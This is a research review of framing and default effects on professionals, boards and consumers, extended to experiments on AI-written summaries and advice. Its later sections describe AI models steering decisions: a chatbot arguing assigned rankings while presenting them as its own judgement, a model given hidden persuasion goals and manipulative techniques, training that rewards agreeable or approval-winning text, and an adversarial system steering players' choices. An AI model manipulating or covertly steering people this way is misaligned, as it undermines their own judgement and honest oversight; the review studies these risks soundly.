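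Deciding for someone else did not detectably reduce the framing effect in any of the experiments. Among the financial advisers, the effect was larger for those choosing for a client. The reported correlations suggest that their responses differed by about 0.6 points between the wordings, compared with about 0.1 for advisers choosing for themselves, although chance could explain the gap (p = 0.077). The advisers choosing for clients also said they relied less on intuition, but they were no more consistent.

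The experiments were large enough to detect a complete reversal of the framing effect when people decided for others, but they could have missed a partial reduction. An earlier study by Raue and colleagues found that psychological distance changed framing effects among physicians and hotel managers. However, it varied distance in time and space along with the person affected, so it can't isolate the effect of being responsible for another person.

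Experience may even increase the effect. In 2014, Reyna and colleagues reported that American intelligence agents showed larger framing effects than college students. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts this because it holds that people rely more on gist as they gain experience.

### Doctors and cancer treatments

The best-known experiment on professionals concerns lung cancer. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients with other conditions to imagine that they had the disease and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some participants read how many patients would die:

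| Of 100 patients | Surgery | Radiation |
|---|---|---|
| Die during or soon after treatment | 10 | 0 |
| Have died by the end of one year | 32 | 23 |
| Have died by the end of five years | 66 | 78 |

Tversky and Kahneman report a study in which people chose between surgery and radiation. Some read how many of every 100 patients would have died by each point, and others read how many would be alive, such as 90 after surgery and 34 after five years. Of those who read about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of those who read about deaths. The effect was no smaller for experienced physicians than for patients. Among the physicians, 84% chose surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording.

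But participants may not have understood the two versions as describing the same facts. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that people reading about deaths added the figures together, which gives 10 + 32 + 66 = 108 deaths among 100 patients for surgery and 101 for radiation. Surgery then looks deadlier, although it leaves more people alive after five years. The survival figures are harder to misread, since the 68 people alive after a year must be among the 90 who survived the operation.

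They repeated the experiment with 150 Italian students, and 81% chose surgery under the survival wording compared with 20% under the mortality wording. Medical students, statistics students and the remaining students each showed the effect. They then rewrote the mortality version so that the numbers could be added, with 10 deaths during surgery, "22 more" by one year and "34 more" by five. The effect disappeared, with 73% choosing surgery under one wording and 71% under the other. Each of these groups had only about 45 people, so a real difference of up to 20 points could have gone unnoticed. In a third experiment, 52% of those who read the original mortality figures said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11% of those who read clearer versions.

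The lung cancer result is therefore weak evidence that doctors violate description invariance, but better evidence that technically correct figures can mislead people with relevant training. Nobody knows how many of the physicians in 1982 misread the figures, and they may have been more used to cumulative death rates than Italian students were.

Those physicians were also imagining themselves as patients rather than treating someone else. In the thesis *Human decision-making in medicine*, physicians chose treatments for groups of patients. The wording affected their choices for people with haemophilia but not for people who injected drugs.

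### Defaults in prescribing software

Hospitals can change the defaults in their prescribing software and use their records to see how doctors' real decisions change. In 2016, Mitesh Patel and colleagues described such a change at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The software began ordering the generic version of a drug unless the doctor ticked a box asking for the brand. The share of prescriptions for generics rose from about 75% to 98%.

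Defaults have a weaker influence on how many opioid tablets doctors prescribe. After two emergency departments introduced a default of 10 tablets, the share of prescriptions for exactly 10 rose from 21% to 43%, so more than half still differed from the default (Delgado and colleagues, 2018). Montoy and colleagues (2020) randomly varied the default quantity in emergency departments. Each extra tablet in the default led doctors to prescribe about 0.19 more, so raising it from 5 to 15 would add roughly two tablets.

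The difference makes sense if defaults matter most when people have no strong view. A doctor seldom has a reason to prefer a brand over an equivalent generic, and may have typed the brand name out of habit. The right number of painkillers depends on the patient, so doctors have more reason to change the default quantity. But a difference of two tablets per prescription adds up across a hospital, even though no individual doctor would notice it.

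### Businesses and green electricity

Companies also leave defaults in place. Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann (2021), in *Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults*, analysed records from two Swiss electricity suppliers with over 200,000 households and 8,000 businesses. The suppliers moved existing customers to a renewable tariff unless they opted out, one in 2009 and the other in 2016. The table, based on the University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change*, shows the share of customers on conventional power.

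| Customers | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, households | 97% | 15% |
| Supplier A, small and medium firms | 97% | 23% |
| Supplier B, households | 98.8% | 11% |
| Supplier B, small and medium firms | 99.3% | 15.3% |

In the sixth year, 71% of supplier A's small and medium firms were still on the green tariff, compared with 80% of its households. According to the Swiss research programme NFP Energie, researchers had expected companies to be more sensitive to price than households, but the difference was only slight. *Default Rules as a Soft Incentive in Promoting Renewable Energy Uptake* (Gewinner, 2019) also found a somewhat smaller effect on businesses than on households in one supplier's data.

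One supplier changed its prices along with the default. According to *Heterogeneity in the effects of green energy defaults*, a set of slides by the same researchers, its business customers had paid 0.15 francs per kilowatt-hour for renewable power by day and 0.12 for conventional power. After the change they paid 0.12 and 0.11, so the premium for green power fell from 25% to 9%. The two effects cannot be separated because no group of customers got the new prices but kept the old default. Still, the lower premium is unlikely to explain a shift of 84 percentage points, since green power remained more expensive and fewer than 1% of firms had been off the conventional tariff before the change.

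We can't tell from the records who in each firm made the decision, or whether anyone did. At a premium of 0.01 francs per kilowatt-hour, a firm using 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year would save 500 francs by opting out, which may not be worth a manager's time. Large companies were free to change supplier, but most also stayed with green power. According to *Climate change* (BBC News), this cost them about $2,300 more a year, a trivial sum for a large company. These results are a good guide to how firms handle software settings and contract renewals that nobody discusses at a meeting, but a poor guide to how they would make a decision about 600 jobs.

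### Whether groups correct for framing

A group could weaken a framing effect if one member restates the problem and the others listen. But voting can strengthen it, even without discussion. Suppose 58% of directors would choose plan A under the "saved" wording and 42% under the "lost" wording. If nine directors vote independently, a majority chooses plan A about 69% of the time under the first wording and 31% under the second. The change in wording therefore shifts the board's chance of choosing plan A by 38 percentage points, compared with 16 for an individual director.

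This happens because individual opinion is almost evenly split, so a small shift often changes which side has the majority. If 80% of individuals chose plan A under one wording and 70% under the other, a majority would choose it 98% and 90% of the time, and the gap would shrink from 10 points to 8. The Norwegian professionals mostly preferred the safe option under both wordings, so a vote among them might well have hidden the effect.

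Real directors talk before they vote, and how this changes the framing effect seems to depend on whether they have all read the same frame. In an experiment Ilan Yaniv published in 2011, discussion amplified the effect in groups whose members had read the same frame and weakened it in groups whose members had read different ones. Directors usually receive the same board paper, so they resemble the groups in which discussion amplified the effect. A director who reads about "400 jobs lost" and argues for the gamble will probably hear similar arguments from colleagues, and may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

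### Having to justify a choice

Directors must often explain their decisions to shareholders, regulators or staff. Mayiwar cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's theory that people who expect to justify a decision are often more resistant to common biases, but does not test it. In a 1999 review, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn about it before they form an opinion, do not know what their audience wants to hear, and expect to be judged on how they decided rather than on the result. If they already know the audience's view, they tend to adopt it.

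A frame that biases a decision-maker is likely to bias an audience that has read it too. *Moral judgments of risky choices* predicts that people blame or praise a decision-maker according to what they would typically have chosen themselves under the same wording. It cites earlier work on moral dilemmas in which people found the safe option more acceptable when they read about gains and the risky option more acceptable when they read about losses. A director who expects this has a reason to choose the option the frame favours, because it is also easier to defend.

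Dorison and Heller (2022), in *Observers Penalize Decision Makers Whose Risk Preferences Are Unaffected by Loss-Gain Framing*, found direct evidence of such a penalty. People trusted decision-makers more, and considered them better leaders, when their choices responded to the frame. In one of three preregistered experiments, participants judged a state governor in a version of the disease problem adapted to Covid. The difference in the governor's perceived effectiveness was d = 0.76, according to a poster by Dorison (2020), which is larger than the framing effect on people's own choices in Many Labs 1. The difference was not detectably smaller among participants who were more educated or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking.

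Observers might have a sensible reason for this penalty. If wording carries information, a leader who ignores it could seem inattentive, or indifferent to the people who stand to lose their jobs. But a chief executive who realises that "200 saved" and "400 lost" describe the same plan, and so makes the same choice under either wording, would satisfy description invariance and could still lose some of the staff's trust.

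### Boards and investment committees

None of these studies observed a board or investment committee making a real decision. The leaders in Norway answered alone, and the Swiss electricity records show only what each company bought. Yaniv's groups had no shareholders to answer to, no shared history and no chair whose opinion the others might already know.

Direct evidence is hard to collect because a board usually considers a major proposal once, from one paper, so nobody sees what it would have decided if the paper had been worded differently. Companies also have little reason to let researchers randomise the wording of a paper about closures. Routine decisions would be easier to study. A bank's credit committee may consider hundreds of similar loans a year, and the bank could randomly describe some by their chance of repayment and others by their chance of default.

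## Experiments with summaries and advice written by AI

Researchers can use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write any number of versions of a text, whereas companies rarely let them reword board papers. Millions of people already read AI-written text when they shop or search online. Researchers have studied its effects in three ways.

In a text audit, researchers compare AI summaries with their sources and count how often the tone or emphasis changes. No readers take part, so an audit can't show whether these changes affect anyone's decisions. In an advice experiment, people make a decision, read or discuss advice from an AI, and then decide again. This measures the effect on decisions, but any change could be due to new facts or arguments in the advice as well as its wording. In a controlled framing experiment, which is the closest equivalent of the disease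 problem, everyone gets the same evidence and the researchers vary only how the AI presents it.

### How summaries differ from their sources

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases on average, ranging from 14.5% to 34.5% depending on the model and the type of text.

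The summaries rarely changed a text from positive to negative or from negative to positive. This happened in at most 4% of any model's review summaries and in fewer than 1% of the interview summaries. Nearly all the changes were into or out of the neutral category. In the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

One published example shows why these changes are hard to interpret. A reviewer likes a tablet's apps and appearance, complains about its storage, speakers and battery, and decides to return it. The summary mentions the apps, the main faults and the decision to return the tablet. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, so the pair counts as a change of framing. But someone who returns a tablet is clearly dissatisfied, and the summary makes this plain. The 21.86% therefore includes some changes that would mislead nobody, and probably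 some inconsistent labelling.

Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries give too much weight to the beginning of a text. They divided each source into thirds and scored how similar each third was in meaning to the summary. In 5.94% of cases, the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third, on a scale where identical texts score 1. These summaries may give too much weight to the beginning, but some reviewers state their verdict first, and a good summary of such a review would also resemble its beginning.

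They then tried 18 methods of reducing these and other errors. Some were instructions to the model, and others changed how it processed the text or selected words. The table shows results for one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the Amazon reviews.

| Method | Sentiment changed | Beginning overweighted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |
| Keep word choice at a steady level of unpredictability | 13.8% | 15.5% |
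| Summarise each third separately, at about equal length | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Tell the model not to omit anything or alter the sentiment | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Shuffle the sentences of the source | 21.2% | 11.5% |

No method improved both measures. The best one for sentiment corrected a net nine reviews in every thousand, but it more than doubled the number of summaries that overweighted the beginning. It works by making negative words less likely, which may help when a model tends to tone down praise, as this one did, but would make a damning review harder to summarise accurately. The results also cast some doubt on the measure of overweighting, since it doubled even when each third of the source got about the same space.

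All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and three of them are small, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a 2026 model would change the tone of a board paper.

Other researchers have audited the summaries that companies show to customers. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give too much weight to fake reviews. The summaries pick out themes that many reviews share, and fake reviews resemble one another more than genuine ones do, so their themes look more common. Another version of the paper, *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, reports that sellers who manipulated their reviews received more positive summaries than other sellers with similar average ratings. Their sales rank also improved more than their competitors' after Amazon introduced the summaries. This evidence is observational, so something else might have helped those sellers. But it shows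 how a summary could accurately report what the reviews have in common and still give shoppers the wrong impression.

*Soft Deception by Design*, a slide deck on the US Federal Trade Commission's website, reports that summaries of hotel reviews were more positive than the reviews themselves, by an average of 0.23 on the study's sentiment scale. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because a summary of perfect reviews cannot be much more positive than the reviews. By contrast, Alessa and colleagues' models more often toned down praise, so a correction designed for one system could make another worse.

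### Buying products after reading a summary

Alessa's team later tested whether altered summaries affect readers. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy*, 70 people took part. Those who read chatbot summaries said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for those who read the original reviews. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes this as customers being 32% more likely to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which makes them about 62% more likely.

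The result does not apply to a typical summary. According to MediaPost's *Chatbot Reviews Are Biased*, the researchers looked for extreme cases, such as summaries that turned clearly negative reviews into positive ones. Such summaries misinform readers, so their effect is not framing in the usual sense. Changes from negative to positive are also uncommon, occurring in between 1.4% and 2.2% of the review summaries in the 2025 audit. If each of those raised purchases by 32 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase across all summaries would be less than one point.

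In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment on the order in which shoppers see reviews and an AI summary of them. They asked 278 Americans to imagine buying a friend a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some bin bags. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then the summary and four customer reviews, with either the summary or the reviews first. After each of these three steps, they rated how likely they were to buy the product on a five-point scale.

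The researchers reversed the judgements in Amazon's own summaries to create a positive and a negative version of each. The two versions differ in their claims about the product, so comparing them does not test the effect of presentation. The order in which participants saw the two sources is purely a matter of presentation, because everyone had seen both by the end. The table shows how far each summary moved an average participant's rating, calculated from Wang and colleagues' regression results.

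| AI summary | Shown before the reviews | Shown after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | −1.35 | −0.56 |
| Positive | +0.30 | +0.21 |

Summaries had more influence when they came first, while the customer reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had a much larger effect than positive ones, possibly in part because the sellers' descriptions had already made the products look good, which left more room for ratings to fall than to rise.

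These figures measure the change in ratings immediately after the summary appeared. When the summary came first, the reviews may then have reversed that change, since participants revised their ratings most when the reviews contradicted what they had read before. The effect of order on the final rating is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests. But the reviews can't reverse the change for people who read only the summary, like a director who reads the AI summary at the top of a board paper and skips the remaining forty pages.

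Participants tended to underrate the summaries. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their ratings more than the reviews did in about 27%. The two figures needn't match, because a text can influence someone without being helpful. Wang and colleagues still think people often fail to notice the influence, and suggest alerting them to it.

### Medical answers and "rhetorical misalignment"

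In Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026), *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, 162 people who reported having medical training or clinical experience answered questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Each person answered about six questions, read an AI analysis of each one, and could then change the answer. The analyses came from eight models, including GPT-5.1 and several small open ones.

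Across 939 answers, accuracy rose from 45.7% before the analyses to 57.5% afterwards. But in 2.81% of cases, averaged over the eight models, people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one. Since fewer than half of the first answers were correct, this amounts to roughly one in sixteen of the answers that were initially correct.

The rate ranged from zero for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 6.6% for a version of Llama that got half its questions wrong. These differences are uncertain because the counts are small. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.4%, for example, appears to represent two answers out of about 80.

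Cheng and colleagues use the results to illustrate what they call rhetorical misalignment, in which an AI presents information in a way that leads people to worse decisions than the information would allow. Their definition compares three expected payoffs:

- R₀, from deciding without the AI
- R, from the decisions people actually make after reading the AI's text
- R*, from the decisions a perfectly rational person would make with the same information

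Rhetorical misalignment occurs whenever R is less than R*. Suppose a board picks the better plan 50% of the time without help and 70% of the time after reading an AI report, but would pick it 80% of the time if it used the report perfectly. The report improves the board's decisions by 20 percentage points, and the 10-point gap between 70% and 80% is the loss from rhetorical misalignment.

The definition is broader than the name suggests because it compares real readers with an ideal one, rather than one wording with another. A director who is too tired to follow a clear report would also fall short of R*, even if no other wording would have helped.

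The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from wording, because the analyses differed in content and correctness as well as in style. People who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it when the model was wrong (10.3%) than when it was right (5.6%). People sometimes change a correct answer simply because they get a second look at the question, so the 5.6% may not be due to bad presentation. Cheng and colleagues had no group that reconsidered without reading an analysis, so nobody knows how often people would have switched without one.

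Participants also explained why they had changed their answers. In 58.9% of the coded explanations, they had deferred to the AI as a reliable or expert source, which Cheng and colleagues classify as authority bias. Calling this a bias seems harsh, because GPT-5.1 was right on 86.7% of its questions, and someone who gets fewer than half right has good reason to defer to it. Participants also wrote these explanations after learning the correct answers, so those who had switched to a wrong one may have been looking for something to blame.

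To separate wording from information, Cheng and colleagues had each model write up the same factual claims about each question. They then used another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in place of human readers, instructing it to answer the question after reading the text, once as a rational decision-maker and once as a person with common cognitive biases. The table shows how often each simulated reader was right.

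| Model that wrote the text | "Rational" reader | "Biased" reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 93.6% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.3% | 91.9% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 86.2% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.1% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The gap between the two readers almost vanished with the three larger commercial models and was about six points with the two small ones. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can affect decisions. But if the texts had differed only in language, the rational reader should have done about equally well on all of them. Instead, its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 76.8%, so the small models probably dropped or garbled some of the claims. The biased reader was also following instructions to be biased. Language models can respond to presentation, but that doesn't make them reliable substitutes for doctors.

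The paper's opening example of framing has a similar problem. It treats "70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" as two descriptions of the same data, but a patient can fail to improve without having an adverse effect. Because the two statements give different facts, a doctor who responded differently to them would not be showing a framing effect.

### Fitting the same evidence to different people

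Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, kept the evidence the same in a preregistered experiment with 240 American investors. Participants ranked three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, a task with no objectively correct answer. They then discussed the companies with a chatbot based on GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The companies were real but anonymized, and each came with market data, an argument for investing and an argument against.

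The researchers assigned the chatbot one of the six possible rankings to argue for, in rotation and without regard to the participant's views. It always stated its ranking, then defended its first choice, then compared the companies in pairs while conceding strengths of the lower-ranked one in each pair, and then summed up. It could use only the facts on display.

For half of the participants, the chatbot also tailored its arguments using a profile of their age, job, education, income, household, location and values. It had to connect every reply to something in the profile. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that a company suited a person who wanted to own something lasting. The researchers separately varied whether the chatbot matched its writing style to the participant's personality.

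Of the participants who received fitted arguments, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The 24-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points. By the bell-curve method, it corresponds to a d of about 0.6, similar to the effect of "saved" versus "die" in Many Labs 1. Matching the chatbot's style to the person's personality had a smaller effect (53.3% against 40.8%), which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

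Most of the extra change was towards the chatbot's ranking. Rahman and colleagues measured the distance between two rankings by adding up how many places each company moved between them, which gives 0, 2 or 4. Fitted arguments increased the average change in people's rankings from 1.02 to 1.72, and the average movement towards the chatbot's ranking from 0.98 to 1.48. Only one of the 240 participants finished further from the chatbot's ranking than they started.

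This is emphasis framing rather than equivalency framing, because the chatbot gave people personal reasons to care about some facts more than others. Hearing that a stable company suits one's retirement plans may be useful, but in this experiment the chatbot would have connected the same job and values to any of the six rankings, so the fit it described did not show which ranking was better for the person. Participants could not have known this, because the chatbot presented the assigned ranking as its own judgement and the researchers explained the assignment only afterwards. The chatbot's facts about the companies matched those on display, but it misled people about where its recommendation came from.

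A drafter could do something similar with the 600-jobs paper. The drafter could tell a director who cares about the town that plan A guarantees a living for 200 local families, and tell one who cares about financial risk that plan A makes the outcome predictable. Both statements could be true, and the drafter could have written an equally personal case for plan B.

Rahman and colleagues found no detectable change in seven ratings of the chatbot, including its trustworthiness, its intelligence and the correctness of its ranking, when it fitted its arguments to participants. The study was too small to rule out modest differences, and the chatbot may have become slightly less likeable. Participants' rating of how much the chatbot had influenced them did rise, from 4.46 to 5.20 on a seven-point scale, but feeling influenced evidently did not stop them from changing their rankings.

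The experiment also gives some idea of how much the chatbot influenced people without fitted arguments. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. The gap between their ratings of the chatbot's first and last choices shifted towards the chatbot's ranking by about 27 points on average. The researchers had assigned the chatbot's rankings without regard to participants' views, so random changes of mind should have cancelled out. The shift is therefore good evidence that the conversation itself moved people. But it was almost the same with fitted arguments (27.6 points) as without them (27.4). Fitting the arguments changed how people ranked the companies without detectably changing how willing they were to invest. Perhaps it mainly affected choices that were already close.

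Participants who had disagreed most with the chatbot at the start moved furthest towards its ranking, partly because they had the most room to move. They were also less inclined to think its ranking was right. Beginner and intermediate investors, as they described themselves, felt more influenced than advanced investors did. They also changed their rankings more often (52.0% compared with 38.6% of advanced investors), although this difference could be due to chance. The participants weren't investing real money and had no earlier opinion of the companies, which were unnamed. A director who has known a business for years might be harder to influence.

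### A donation that advice did not change

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied a decision with real money. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. One group first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, another discussed it with a human participant, and a third received no advice. The preregistered study included 572 people, counting the human advisers.

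| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From the chatbot | £25.80 |
| From another person | £28.30 |
| None | £30.40 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. For the comparison between the chatbot and no advice, the data were about 2.4 times as likely if advice made no difference as if it did, which is weak evidence that it made none. Working back from the test statistic gives a plausible range for the chatbot's effect on donations, from a reduction of about £10 to an increase of about £1. A £10 reduction would be a third of the average donation, so the study does not rule out a sizeable effect.

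People who received advice also had to state a provisional donation before the conversation, while those without advice decided only once. Those who received advice made final donations close to their first ones, perhaps because they were reluctant to change a figure they had already named. That reluctance would make any advice look less effective than it was.

The results probably differ mainly because this chatbot was not trying to persuade anyone. Its instructions described the decision and told it to stay on topic, but gave it no position to defend. It tended to agree with people, affirming their plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never openly challenged them. Rahman and colleagues' chatbot had a fixed goal, and its position did not depend on what the participant already thought.

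The two experiments also involved different decisions. Most people have some idea of how generous they want to be, but few have a settled view about three unnamed drug companies. Together, the experiments suggest that a chatbot arguing for a position can change people's choices when their preferences are weak, but they don't suggest that just any conversation with a chatbot will. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to give the donation chatbot a target amount and see whether people moved towards it.

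People's opinions of the chatbot were a poor guide to its influence in both studies. Participants in the donation experiment rated it far more trustworthy (d = 0.92) and convincing (d = 0.91) than the human advisers, yet gave about the same amount. In the investment experiment, fitted arguments changed people's rankings but hardly affected their ratings of the chatbot. An organisation that surveyed its staff about an AI adviser could therefore miss a change in their decisions, or infer one that had not happened.

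Asking the model for its own view would not have helped either. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. But in conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested.

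## How an AI that controls presentation could steer an organisation's decisions

Participants in the chatbot experiments read or discussed one piece of advice and then decided for themselves. Inside an organisation, an AI system may help prepare a decision at several stages, and the people who make the decision may see only the last stage.

Suppose the organisation with 600 jobs at risk uses an AI system to prepare its board papers. Managers submit forty pages of forecasts. The system condenses them to one page, lists the plans, compares each plan with a baseline, puts one figure in a box at the top and fills in a recommendation on the decision form. The covering email tells directors that the recommendation will take effect on Friday unless somebody objects. Every sentence may be true, but preparing the papers this way involved six choices about presentation.

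### Six choices about presentation

The table matches each choice to a mechanism and separates what researchers have measured from what someone would have to infer about a board.

| Choice | Mechanism | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the summary stresses | Emphasis framing | An AI summary moved shoppers' ratings more when they read it before the customer reviews | Directors who can question the managers respond in the same way |
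| Which plans appear, and in what order | Contrast between options, and the order of people's thoughts | People chose differently between two lotteries after seeing a third, and after researchers changed which option they thought about first | The order of plans on a page affects a board |
| The baseline for comparison | Reference point | Norwegian managers leaned slightly further towards risk when they read about losses | The wording still matters to directors who know how many people the organisation employs |
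| The figure in the box | Salience | Shoppers bought less when shelf tags included the tax | Directors neglect a cost that appears only in an appendix |
| The recommendation on the form | A default that people may read as advice | Doctors prescribed more generic drugs when the software selected them | Directors accept a pre-filled answer to a major, disputed question |
| What happens if nobody replies | A default that takes effect through inaction | Most Swiss firms stayed on a green electricity tariff that they had not requested | A board lets a major decision go through in silence |

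The evidence on defaults comes from records of real but routine decisions. The evidence on order is weaker, because it concerns the order of people's thoughts and not the order of options on a page. Nobody has measured all six choices together, and their effects probably don't simply add up. For example, the tick on the form changes nothing for a director who already favours plan A because of the summary.

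Some of these choices are also hard to see in the finished paper. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, summarise a workshop at which thirty experts discussed AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They warn that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important step happened earlier, for instance in a search or in a task that one agent passed to another. They also think that a bias in one step can shape later steps. These are expert judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the example. If the system drops a third plan while it searches the forecasts, a director who reads the finished paper can't tell that the plan existed. That would be omission rather than framing, and the director couldn't tell which had occurred.

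### How small shifts add up

Suppose an organisation considers 400 finely balanced proposals a year, each with a 50% chance of approval. If a frame raises that chance to 60%, the expected number of approvals rises from 200 to 240. No single approval would look odd, because reviewers might well have approved that proposal anyway.

By the bell-curve method, a shift from 50% to 60% corresponds to a d of about 0.25. The experiments on Norwegian professionals found smaller effects. Effects of that size would add between 24 and 29 approvals instead of 40. Even that may be an overestimate, because those experiments compared two opposite wordings, and the shift from a neutrally worded paper could be smaller.

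The calculation also assumes that every proposal is borderline, that the frame always favours approval and that the organisation can approve as many proposals as it likes. If reviewers would otherwise approve only 5% of the proposals, a d of 0.25 adds about 13 approvals. If the budget covers exactly 200 projects, wording all 400 proposals favourably adds no approvals, but wording only some of them favourably would still change which ones are funded.

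Now suppose that five people vote on each proposal. If each has a 50% chance of supporting it, a majority forms half the time. If the frame raises each person's chance to 60%, the probability of at least three votes in favour is:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 ≈ 0.68

A shift of 10 percentage points for each person becomes one of 18 points for the group, so about 73 more proposals out of 400 would pass.

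This result assumes that all five people read the same frame and vote independently. If four always copied the chair, the proposal would pass 60% of the time, the same as if the chair decided alone. If only two people read the AI's version and the other three read a neutral one, it would pass 57.5% of the time. The effect is also weaker when most people already agree, as in the earlier example of nine directors. Yaniv found that discussion can strengthen the effect when everyone has read the same frame.

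### An operator's instruction

If an AI's papers favoured approval, the cause could be an instruction from its operator, a side effect of its training, or an aim of its own. Any of these could produce the same paper, but the evidence for them differs a great deal.

An operator is whoever configures the system. It could be a department head who wants plan A approved, or a software vendor that wants its customer to buy more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested how the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro, behaves under such instructions. Its nine experiments involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. They then either talked to the model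 or read a set of cards, and answered again.

In every conversation, the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. For some participants, the researchers told it to use particular manipulative techniques. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. Another model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal.

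More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence. On public policy, talking to the model changed people's views more often than reading the cards did, but the instruction to manipulate made no detectable difference. In the investment task, the instruction made the model better at strengthening opinions people already held. In the supplement task, the model given only a goal strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did. Results for India differed from those for Britain and the United States in nearly all comparisons, so an organisation can't assume that a finding from one country holds in another.

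The model could persuade people with sound arguments as well as manipulation, so these changes of opinion do not measure manipulation alone. The cards also favoured one side, so the experiments compared a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading material, not with neutral advice.

The study is good evidence that a model will follow an instruction to manipulate, but weaker evidence about board papers, because Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as distinct from nudging. None of their eight techniques involves a default, the order of options or the choice between "saved" and "lost", so a model could avoid all eight and still preselect plan A. In a post about the research, Google DeepMind (2026) says it will next study how images, audio, video and the ability to act as an agent affect manipulation.

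The experiment in which a chatbot tailored its investment arguments to each person comes closer, but the researchers set the chatbot's goal there too.

### A side effect of training

Steering could also develop without anyone intending it. Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgements of their answers, and Jenkins and colleagues cite evidence that such training can favour agreeable answers over truthful ones. Suppose a company trains its drafting system on whether directors approve each paper. If papers that use "saved" are approved more often than papers that use "lost", training will make the system more likely to write "saved", even if it has no concept of persuasion.

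An older experiment shows that a learning system can find such a method by itself. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a game in which people repeatedly choose between two squares and see a smiling face if the choice earns a reward. They first trained a neural network on records of 484 players to predict people's choices. They then trained a second system against this simulated player and rewarded it whenever the player chose a target square.

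The second system decided in advance which square would give a reward in each round, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game. It learned to place the target's rewards in rounds when the player was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square and see them. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70% of the time on average, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest.

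The system influenced people through the timing of rewards, not through wording. Dezfouli and colleagues chose the target, and the system learned how to reach it. A company that trained its drafting system on approvals would be doing something similar, with approval as the target. But it would have far less data, because a board may consider a few dozen papers a year, while a player makes a new choice every few seconds. A vendor that collected decisions from thousands of customers would be less short of data.

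Evidence about ordinary chatbots is more indirect. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own decisions. In one test, a simulated user has an unusual value, such as a liking for palindromes, and must choose between it and a conventional one, such as money. A model scores badly if it steers the user towards the conventional one.

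Overall, the models' support for users' control was low to moderate. Anthropic's models had the best results across the six behaviours but the worst on this test, so a good general score doesn't rule out steering. Sturgeon and colleagues found no consistent link between the six behaviours and either a model's capabilities or its training to follow instructions, which is evidence against the simple explanation that such training causes steering. The test has limits, because it concerns open advice instead of framing, other language models did the scoring, and someone who mentions palindromes while choosing a job might welcome a reminder about the salary.

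### A system's own aim

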